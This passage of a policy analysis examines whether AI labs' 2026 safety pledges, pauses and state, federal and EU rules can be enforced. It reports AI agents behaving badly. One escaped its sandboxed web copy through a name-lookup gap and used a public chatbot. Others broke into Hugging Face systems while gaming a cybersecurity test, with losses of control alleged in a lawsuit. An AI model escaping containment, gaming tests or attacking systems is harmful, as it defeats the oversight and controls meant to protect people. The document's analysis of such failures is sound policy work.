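The September pause was broader. On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the system that translates website names into addresses, reached the real internet and used a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved outside tools.

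In arguing that the run was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the first assumption failed, OpenAI said it would resume the run only after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the system further. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI ended live internet access for its frontier models during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

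Eleven days without training is expensive for a company whose rivals carry on, but OpenAI paused after a fault in its own system, and continuing would have risked a worse accident and a much bigger scandal. It's easier to accept a delay when a danger has just appeared than when it is only predicted in a policy. The episode does show that a large lab can stop its most advanced training at short notice, which some people had doubted was practical.

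### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Amodei had been moving towards a slowdown since the summer. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI was advancing much faster because AI systems were now helping to build their successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's so they could check whether the company followed its safety practices.

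*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, when a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security could keep up.

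Anthropic's policy doesn't seem to have required the delay. In April the company had added a sentence saying that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate. Anthropic chose both the length of the delay and the standard it has to meet, and it will decide in January whether it has met that standard. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied.

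Anthropic also gave up staff time. It had already moved dozens of technical employees from building models to safety and security work, and it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These moves may matter more than six weeks of calendar time, because those people will not be improving the next model when training starts.

### How much did the delay cost, and how much did it achieve?

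*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when leading US companies are so close together. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay cuts the lead in half.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, less than two weeks after they had begun trading. The rise is some evidence that investors did not expect a large loss of revenue, but it is weak because newly listed shares often move sharply, and rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Investors may also have thought that a reputation for caution helps to sell AI to businesses.

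That reputation matters to recruits too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies soon take an interest in the same practices. An AI lab depends on a small number of sought-after researchers, so R in the cost test may be larger for a lab than for the maker of a weather app. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue" or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

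Anthropic had reason to worry about its reputation that month. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared days before Anthropic's shares began trading that the company was not a safe AI lab, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day trading began. The delay may therefore have been partly a response to critics, but it would still be a real delay.

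The effect on safety is probably small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives estimates from a model by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's research continues. If its scientists find a better training method in December, they can use it in January, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

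The group expects more from another step that Amodei announced. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. He also proposed that the law require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

| Waiting period, if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
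|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that the wait applies to each improvement in the models, an assumption Lifland calls generous. Anthropic has described its 14-day version as an experiment, so the company could end it at any time without breaking its word.

Häggström (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the offer of 14 days is so short it left him almost speechless. He assumes that six more generations of Claude might separate today's models from extremely powerful ones, so the waits would total at most 84 days. Lifland agrees that far more time is needed and wants the industry to pause this kind of research while governments negotiate, but he sees some value in the 14 days as practice for a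 longer wait.

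## How far does the cookie case predict what AI labs will do?

The cookie case predicts fairly well which parts of a pledge AI labs give up, but it is a poor guide to when and why they do so. Of four predictions drawn from Google's retreat, two fit the AI record, one fails and one has not been tested. Research on thousands of chemical factories gives broader support for the general doubt about unenforced promises than the case of one browser does.

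### Four predictions and the AI record

Much of the AI record was already public when these predictions were made, so a match between them is weaker evidence than it would be if the predictions dated from 2020.

| Prediction from the cookie case | What AI labs have done | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Companies delay a pledge with exit conditions before they drop it | Anthropic removed its pause pledge in one step, and OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team without announcing any delay | Fails |
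| They present a reversal as an update | Labs have weakened safety frameworks by publishing new versions | Fits, but proves little |
| They keep the cheap parts and drop the costly ones | Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but dropped the pause and the promise of security against state hackers | Mostly fits |
| Outsiders who doubt a deadline do not prepare for it | No major AI pledge has set a date that outsiders had to prepare for | Untested |

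Google could postpone its phase-out because it had set a date. Most AI safety pledges instead have a trigger, such as a model reaching a dangerous level of ability, so there is no date to postpone. A company can still change the trigger, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it raised its threshold for automated research. Counting that as a delay would make the prediction that labs will delay their pledges almost impossible to disprove. A better prediction for future cases is that companies will postpone pledges that have dates and redefine pledges that have triggers.

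Labs do present reversals as updates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares successive versions of the frameworks of xAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, and finds that some commitments, such as an earlier promise of outside testing of safeguards, became weaker or vaguer. Neither company published a log explaining its changes, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had learned something or wanted more freedom.

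Anthropic was more candid than Google. Williams and Freund note that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of its policy, said the biggest change in the new version was the move away from implied promises to pause. But this prediction is too easy to satisfy, because labs write safety frameworks intending to revise them, and few companies in any industry announce that they are breaking a promise.

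The prediction about the cheap and costly parts of a pledge is more informative. Google kept four of the ten web tools that Grib and colleagues tracked, but none of the three main advertising tools. CHIPS, the most popular of the four, appeared on about half of the sites they visited. It required little of ad companies, since their ordinary cookies still worked.

Anthropic's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons don't fit as well, because they were expensive to develop and still use computing power. But Anthropic had already paid to develop them, and the savings from scrapping them would have been much smaller than the damage to its reputation. It had not yet built the security against state hackers that it stopped promising. Labs seem to keep the safeguards they have already paid for and drop promises that would require new spending.

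No AI pledge has yet put outsiders in the position of the ad firms that doubted Google's deadline, but outside review of AI labs may run into the same problem. Anthropic argues that it can't commit to broader review because no well-established organisations exist to do it. Williams and Freund reply that a commitment to work with such organisations would be a "credible demand signal". A potential reviewer has little reason to hire specialists if a lab can drop the requirement next year, just as the boot shop's ad firm had little reason to rebuild its systems. Nobody has measured how many potential reviewers are holding back for this reason.

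### Who pays for keeping the promise

Removing the cookies would mainly have cut other companies' income, and might have raised Google's share of the advertising market, whereas a lab that pauses gives up its own sales. AI labs are therefore more likely to break their pledges, especially if they are young companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that many labs are start-ups with enormous losses, whose owners and managers probably worry about survival as well as market share. Google's own AI lab has less to fear because its parent company can support it with advertising revenue.

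But the same difference removes one of Google's main obstacles. Publishers and ad tech firms complained to the CMA because they stood to lose money. A lab's competitors gain customers when it pauses, so they have no reason to ask a regulator to block the pause. Anthropic needed nobody's permission to postpone its next model in November 2026. Labs therefore have a stronger motive to abandon a pause than Google had to keep the cookies, but they can carry one out more easily.

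### One browser against several racing labs

Google would have lost few Chrome users by blocking third-party cookies, since Safari and Firefox already blocked them, but an AI lab's customers can switch to a competitor with a better model.

A hypothetical lab earns $1 billion a month, and its next model would add $100 million a month. A two-month pause costs the lab $200 million if every customer waits. If a rival releases its own model during the pause and a tenth of the customers leave for a year, the lab loses another $1.2 billion, so keeping the same promise costs seven times as much. If all the labs paused together, the cost would fall back to about $200 million.

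Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models such a race mathematically. Three equally careful labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that moves faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but it takes into account only a third of the extra danger it creates, because the other labs bear the rest. Gan calculates how much a month of delay must reduce the total hazard, a measure of accumulated risk, before a lab will accept it:

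N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much a lab prefers money now to money later. κ (kappa) is how strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With Gan's figures, this is

3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 50% = 8.25%.

If a rule held every lab to the same speed, no lab could get ahead by rushing, and the labs together would take all the danger into account. They would then accept a month of delay that reduced the danger by only 0.25%, while a racing lab would require a reduction 33 times as large.

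Gan also calculates that if one lab almost stopped its capability research, its rivals would cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. If all three labs slowed down equally, the probability would fall to 6%. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

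The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of competition so that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on research. The model therefore can't show how hard real labs are racing. Even with a starting risk of 25%, a racing lab requires about seven times as much from a month of delay as a common rule would. The model leaves out sales to customers and damage to reputation, which could make a lab more willing to keep its word.

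Gan's result weakens Anthropic's argument that a lone pause could make the world less safe. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint removes about a quarter as much risk as a common rule would. But all the labs take the same safety precautions, so the model does not cover the case that worried Anthropic most, in which a careful lab loses ground to a reckless one.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one AI lab weakens its standards, competition gives others a reason to follow. Apple and Mozilla kept blocking third-party cookies after Google abandoned its phase-out, so the cookie case probably understates this risk for AI.

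### Slow harm and sudden harm

Tracking caused harm gradually, so Google never urgently had to remove the cookies. An AI system could cause serious damage within hours. How this difference affects an AI lab's pledge depends on whether something has already gone wrong.

Before an accident, the cost of a pause is certain, while the danger is disputed and the tests are ambiguous, which favours dropping the pledge. After an accident, continuing becomes much harder to defend. In the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its own training. OpenAI's September pause also followed an accident. Pausing only after accidents does little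 to help if the first serious one is also the worst.

Speed also matters for enforcement. The CMA took thirteen months to turn its investigation of Google into binding commitments. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly produce a coherent line of code four years ago and now write most of the code at the major AI companies. An AI regulator that took as long as the CMA might end up with rules for a model that the lab had already replaced.

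### Trust as part of the product

Businesses give labs confidential information, so they care about a lab's reputation, as do recruits. A lab therefore risks more by breaking a pledge than a browser maker does. When employees of the leading labs published their statement on slowing down, OpenAI replied publicly that the world may need to pace AI's advance "at some point in the future", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The reply doesn't commit OpenAI to anything yet, but it shows that the company felt it had to answer.

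It is unclear how much trust a lab loses when it drops a pledge. Williams and Freund report that some people lost confidence in Anthropic's commitments after it dropped the pause pledge. They give no figures for lost customers or recruits, and investors still bought Anthropic's shares when it went public nine months later. The need for trust makes a lab more likely to keep promises that outsiders can check. It may do little for promises they can't check, because a lab can earn trust by making those whether or not it keeps them.

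### What happened when the chemical industry made promises

Chemical companies faced a similar problem in the 1980s. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands, the public distrusted the whole industry. In 1989 the main US trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own pollution targets and assessed their own progress. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had a policy of expelling persistent offenders but had not used it.

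King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme worked, using government records of toxic releases from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the releases by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry. Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began, and they did not improve faster afterwards. In the simplest comparison they improved more slowly, but the gap was not statistically significant after allowing for lasting differences between firms. King and Lenox suggest that some companies may have used membership as a "smoke screen" that made good and bad performers look alike.

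Comparisons like this can mislead because companies choose whether to join. Firms that struggle with pollution may join to get help, which makes the programme look worse than it is, while firms that were going to clean up anyway would make it look better if they joined. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this by predicting whether a company would join from facts about its other plants. If political pressure in New Jersey pushes a company into the programme, for example, its Louisiana plant becomes a member for reasons unrelated to pollution there. They studied 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no reduction in pollution due to membership. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution per employee was 7% to 9% higher than comparable non-members'.

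The programme later required members to obtain certification from outside auditors. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so a study of this size could miss a modest benefit, but the result does not support the idea that audits alone are enough.

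King and Lenox report that the industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half in the same period, and that non-members reduced theirs faster after the programme began. Studies of voluntary programmes may therefore underestimate their benefits. The US Environmental Protection Agency notes in a review of such programmes (EPA (2016)) that every polluter faces a threat of regulation. If that threat makes non-members clean up too, comparing them with members will not reveal its effect. The agency describes the evidence on national voluntary programmes as mixed.

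### When self-regulation has worked better

Legal pressure seems to affect whether companies keep voluntary commitments. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act that had committed to policing themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace enforcement that deters offenders.

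A companion study by Toffel and Short, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but the evidence was strong only for facilities with clean records. This is a reason to forecast each AI lab's behavior from its own record instead of making one forecast for the whole industry.

King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with US nuclear power, where an industry body inspects the plants. Twice that body passed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had few companies, and regulation limited competition between them. AI has few leading companies too, but they compete fiercely. Amodei's call for a law that would let the government block dangerous releases suggests that US labs don't yet face a regulator with comparable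 powers.

King and Lenox studied thousands of factories, but they warn that their research covers only one programme. They could do the study only because US law made the factories report their emissions, and they thought a similar one would be almost impossible in many industries. Outsiders have no comparable figures for AI labs, which makes it easier for a lab to sign a pledge and do little.

### Does the analogy mislead?

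The best argument against the analogy is that the causes of Google's retreat have no obvious counterpart in AI. Google gave up mainly because a competition regulator was supervising the removal of cookies and the replacement tools performed poorly. A lab can stop training without building a substitute first, and no competition authority has objected to a pause. On this view, the cookie pledge and the pause pledge are alike only in that both were abandoned.

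Some lab leaders also believe that AI could cause a global catastrophe, a fear that nobody at Google had about third-party cookies. And Anthropic and OpenAI have already stopped important work at their own expense, whereas Google never switched off the cookies for more than 1% of Chrome users.

The objection is right about the causes, so the cookie case is no guide to when a lab will retreat. But the two pledges share a weakness. Google needed publishers and ad firms to be ready, and Anthropic came to think its pledge made sense only if other labs and governments acted too. Each company could decide for itself that the others had not done enough.

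One difference between the pledges strengthens the case for doubt. Google's pledge allowed it to carry on as before if its tools weren't ready, while Anthropic's required it to stop if its safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic's design was much better, because being unprepared would cost the company money instead of saving it. Anthropic still removed the pledge before it had to stop.

The labs made real sacrifices in 2026, but they chose most of them as events unfolded. This shows that a lab will sometimes slow down, but not that a promise made years earlier will make it do so. The best evidence against the cookie analogy would be a lab holding back a finished model for months because of a rule it wrote in advance, while competitors release theirs. Anthropic faces a weaker version of that test in January 2027, when it must decide whether to extend its training delay. Extending it would suggest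 that Anthropic takes its standard seriously, though it set that standard only weeks earlier.

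## Can the rules now placed on AI labs be enforced?

Regulators can enforce some of the rules on AI labs, mainly those that require labs to publish documents and tell the truth. The European Union has the strongest powers, since it can fine a lab that fails to reduce serious risks and can restrict sales of its models. California can fine a lab that breaks its own safety framework, but the lab can rewrite the framework first. The White House accord of September 2026 carries no penalty.

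The six questions used earlier to compare privacy rules also work here. The answers differ most on who can change the promise.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them and have a board committee review the results. The signers left open whether these steps should later become law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

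The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on some with Trump's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Create a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
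| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for the technical controls that will keep models safe |
| 31 January 2027 | Set its own minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

The dates are an improvement, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But they do little to define the auditor's work. A lab that hires a firm to confirm that its safety team meets every month would meet the deadline, and so would a lab that lets its auditor spend three months testing unreleased models. Stan points out that no rule sets a date by which the auditors must finish. The labs also write their own control standards, so an auditor may check a lab only against those. Google paid for its monitor too, but the CMA had to approve the choice, and the commitments specified what the monitor would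 check.

The government has some informal influence. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC lead its AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In October the task force told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If a lab falsely claimed to have hired an auditor, the FTC could probably treat that as deception, as it did with Google's false statement about Safari, but a lab that openly withdrew from the accord would not be deceiving anyone.

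An earlier federal scheme has the same limit. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), labs can give security agencies early access to their models, but the agencies cannot block a launch.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside testers and protects its model weights.

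The main advance is that the law now requires labs to "comply with" their own safety frameworks. Before 2026, a lab that ignored its framework risked only its reputation. Labs must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. They must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance, though good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time are exempt. The law also protects staff who work on these risks if they report violations.

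SB 53 requires labs to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but it defines them narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the attack would count only if it did catastrophic harm or if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. The law defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

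Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 considerably to reduce opposition. They dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some types of incident to those that cause actual harm (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). OpenAI had opposed the law but wanted it to go further after the Hugging Face attack (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

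Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, though watchdog groups can publicise breaches. One such group, the Midas Project, has accused OpenAI of violations twice. In February it complained about the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI defended, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September the group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control.

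### Rewriting the framework first

If a lab makes a "material modification" to its framework, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and "a justification for that modification within 30 days". The lab does not need anyone's permission. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, points out that the law does not define that term. The law also sets no standard for the justification, so it might be enough for a lab to say that its competitors have weaker rules.

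An invented example shows what this allows. A lab's framework forbids releasing any model that scores above 60 on a test of virus-making skills until the lab's filters block 99% of dangerous requests. In March the lab's new model scores 65, and the filters block only 95%.

| What the lab does | Does it break SB 53? |
|---|---|
| Waits until the filters block 99% | No |
| Releases the model under the old framework | Yes |
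| Releases the model, then raises the threshold to 70 a week later | Yes, because the old rule still applied on release day |
| Raises the threshold to 70, then releases the model | Probably not, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days |

The last two rows differ only in the order of two events. Because the lab has 30 days to publish, customers could use the model for several weeks before learning that the threshold has moved. But the lab would have to publish a summary of its test results on release day, so an alert reader might notice the model's score of 65 and ask questions.

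Anthropic's February 2026 revision, which removed its pause pledge, would have passed this test because the company published the new policy together with its reasons. The law may not have applied to the pledge at all. Williams and Freund mention that Anthropic has a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its statutory duties. The attorney general could argue that the older policy is also a safety framework, since SB 53 defines one broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. Even if a court agreed, the law would have required only publication and a justification.

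A second problem is that SB 53 punishes labs for breaking their promises, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep ambitious ones out of the legal document. A promise of specific safeguards is much easier to break than a promise to "consider appropriate measures."

There are good reasons to let labs revise their frameworks, however. Anthropic's old thresholds relied on tests that turned out to be ambiguous, and a law preventing changes to them would have preserved that flaw. Williams and Freund think frameworks should keep changing as models improve. The legislature also aimed mainly for transparency, and requiring a public explanation has some value, because a lab may keep its safeguards if it has no reason for lowering them that it would want to publish.

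A waiting period would keep most of this flexibility. Labs could strengthen their rules immediately but would have to give, say, 60 days' notice before weakening them. In the example, the lab might gain nothing by changing its threshold in March, because its filters might be ready by the time the new threshold applied. The notice period would also give the attorney general time to ask questions, much as the CMA's waiting period would have done.

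A lab could commit to giving notice before it changes its safety framework, without waiting for lawmakers. SB 53 requires each framework to cover how the lab will update it, and requires the lab to comply with its framework. If a framework promised 60 days' notice of changes, changing it without that notice would probably break the law.

### Are the fines large enough?

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). That is about $75,000 a minute, so the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 equals roughly 13 minutes of revenue. The table converts other penalties to revenue time at the same rate.

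| Law | Maximum fine for a company | Equivalent in OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 40 minutes |
| US antitrust law, for taking part in a cartel | $100 million, or more in some cases | 22 hours |
| EU AI Act | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover | 11 days |

If delaying a model by two months would cost a lab $200 million in sales, even a certain fine of $1 million would give it almost no reason to delay. The EU's maximum fine for a company with OpenAI's revenue is about $1.2 billion, so a 17% chance of paying it would outweigh the $200 million. Regulators seldom start with the maximum, so the chance of a fine would have to be higher than 17% to make the delay worthwhile.

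SB 53 may have more effect through reputation. An accusation from a watchdog is easy to dispute, but a court ruling that a lab broke its own safety rules would worry business customers and recruits. That effect depends on the attorney general bringing a case.

Older laws can cost a lab much more. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public its tests were strictly controlled while failing to follow its own policies, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

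The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and a court decides what counts as one. If a judge counted each of 400,000 misled Californians as a violation, the maximum would be $1 billion. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major lab has identified. The court has not yet decided whether any of the claims are true.

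Private groups are using the same law. Four days earlier, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to the fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want to stop further development. Their first step will be difficult, because private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property themselves.

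### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that.

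New York's law improves on California's in two ways. Labs must report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will supervise them. A specialised office can question labs before anything goes wrong, whereas an attorney general usually acts afterwards. But both laws have the same central weakness, because they rely on frameworks that the labs write.

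### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act has applied to makers of general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, since August 2025. Makers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to impose fines. It can also demand safeguards, restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the EU market.

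A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Labs that sign the safety chapter write their own frameworks, as labs do in California. They must give the regulator access to each version and explain what they changed and why. The chapter also says they should go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, which resembles the promise Anthropic dropped in February.

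A lab, however, can't rewrite the Act. In the virus test example, raising the threshold from 60 to 70 might satisfy SB 53, but the Commission could still decide that the lab had failed to reduce a systemic risk. Dropping its plan released Google from its commitments to the CMA, but a lab that dropped a plan would still have the duty to reduce such risks for as long as it sold the model in the EU.

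The EU's rules also have weaknesses. A lab can avoid them by keeping a model out of Europe, and it is hard for the Commission to regulate models that a company uses only in its own research. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during that kind of internal testing. The public may also learn less from the EU's rules than from California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that SB 53 requires public reports, while the EU requires similar disclosures to regulators. The Commission has had the power to impose fines for only four months, so nobody knows yet how willing it is to fine a large American company.

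### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a charity, so state attorneys general had a say when it reorganised its business in October 2025. Its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the directors.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions before they let OpenAI's recapitalization plan proceed. The Foundation's safety committee can require safeguards or stop a release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

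These conditions are stronger than a voluntary pledge, since OpenAI can't change them just by announcing a new version. They also change who decides whether to delay a model. A safety committee that ignores profit might do so even if no fine were possible.

But outsiders can't see how the committee decides, and things can also go wrong outside a release. The models that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were experimental. The attorneys general can investigate, but the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than "a smattering of publicly available information". Bonta was asking a court to make the company safer thirteen months after he announced the concessions.

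### Anthropic's trust and its shareholders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the directors. A lab under pressure would be most tempted to argue that its model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. Under Anthropic's February 2026 policy, the trust and the board must approve a risk report if the company's decision to go ahead rests partly on that argument.

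The trust can therefore stop some decisions, but nobody outside Anthropic can make it do so. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. The arrangement protects the company from impatient investors unless they make up nearly all of its shareholders.

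Since its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic has also had legal duties to investors. It must publish regular financial reports and must not mislead shareholders about anything important, which can include safety. If it told shareholders it had a safeguard that it didn't have, they could sue once the truth came out and the share price fell. According to Duball, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots.

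Listing also made it easier to enforce Anthropic's public purpose. Shareholders of an unlisted Delaware public benefit corporation need 2% of its shares to sue directors for failing to balance profit and purpose, which would be $20 billion of shares in a company worth $1 trillion. Once the company is listed, $2 million of shares is enough. But courts tend to defer to directors on how to balance the two, so a lawsuit would have to show more than that they made a debatable choice.

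Securities law punishes false statements, but it gives companies considerable protection when they describe their plans with suitable warnings. A lab that openly says its next model is dangerous and then releases it has not misled its shareholders.

### Could federal law override the states?

Congress can override any part of SB 53 with federal law. An earlier attempt to override state AI rules failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Duball reported at the end of September 2026 that Congress was still at an impasse and that Trump opposed federal AI legislation.

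In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the group would have to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, xAI has argued that a California law requiring a summary of training data takes its trade secrets without compensation. That argument would be weaker against SB 53, another California law, which lets labs redact trade secrets as long as they explain why.

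For safety, the best outcome might be a federal law that replaced the state rules with stronger ones, and the worst would be one that replaced them with only the accord's voluntary steps.

### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | What act does it require? | Who can change it? | Who checks? | What does a breach cost? | What remains if the company drops its plan? | Whose interest must the enforcer serve? |
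|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Hire an auditor, set up controls and a board committee | The signers | The task force and auditors the companies hire | No stated penalty | Nothing | No legal enforcer |
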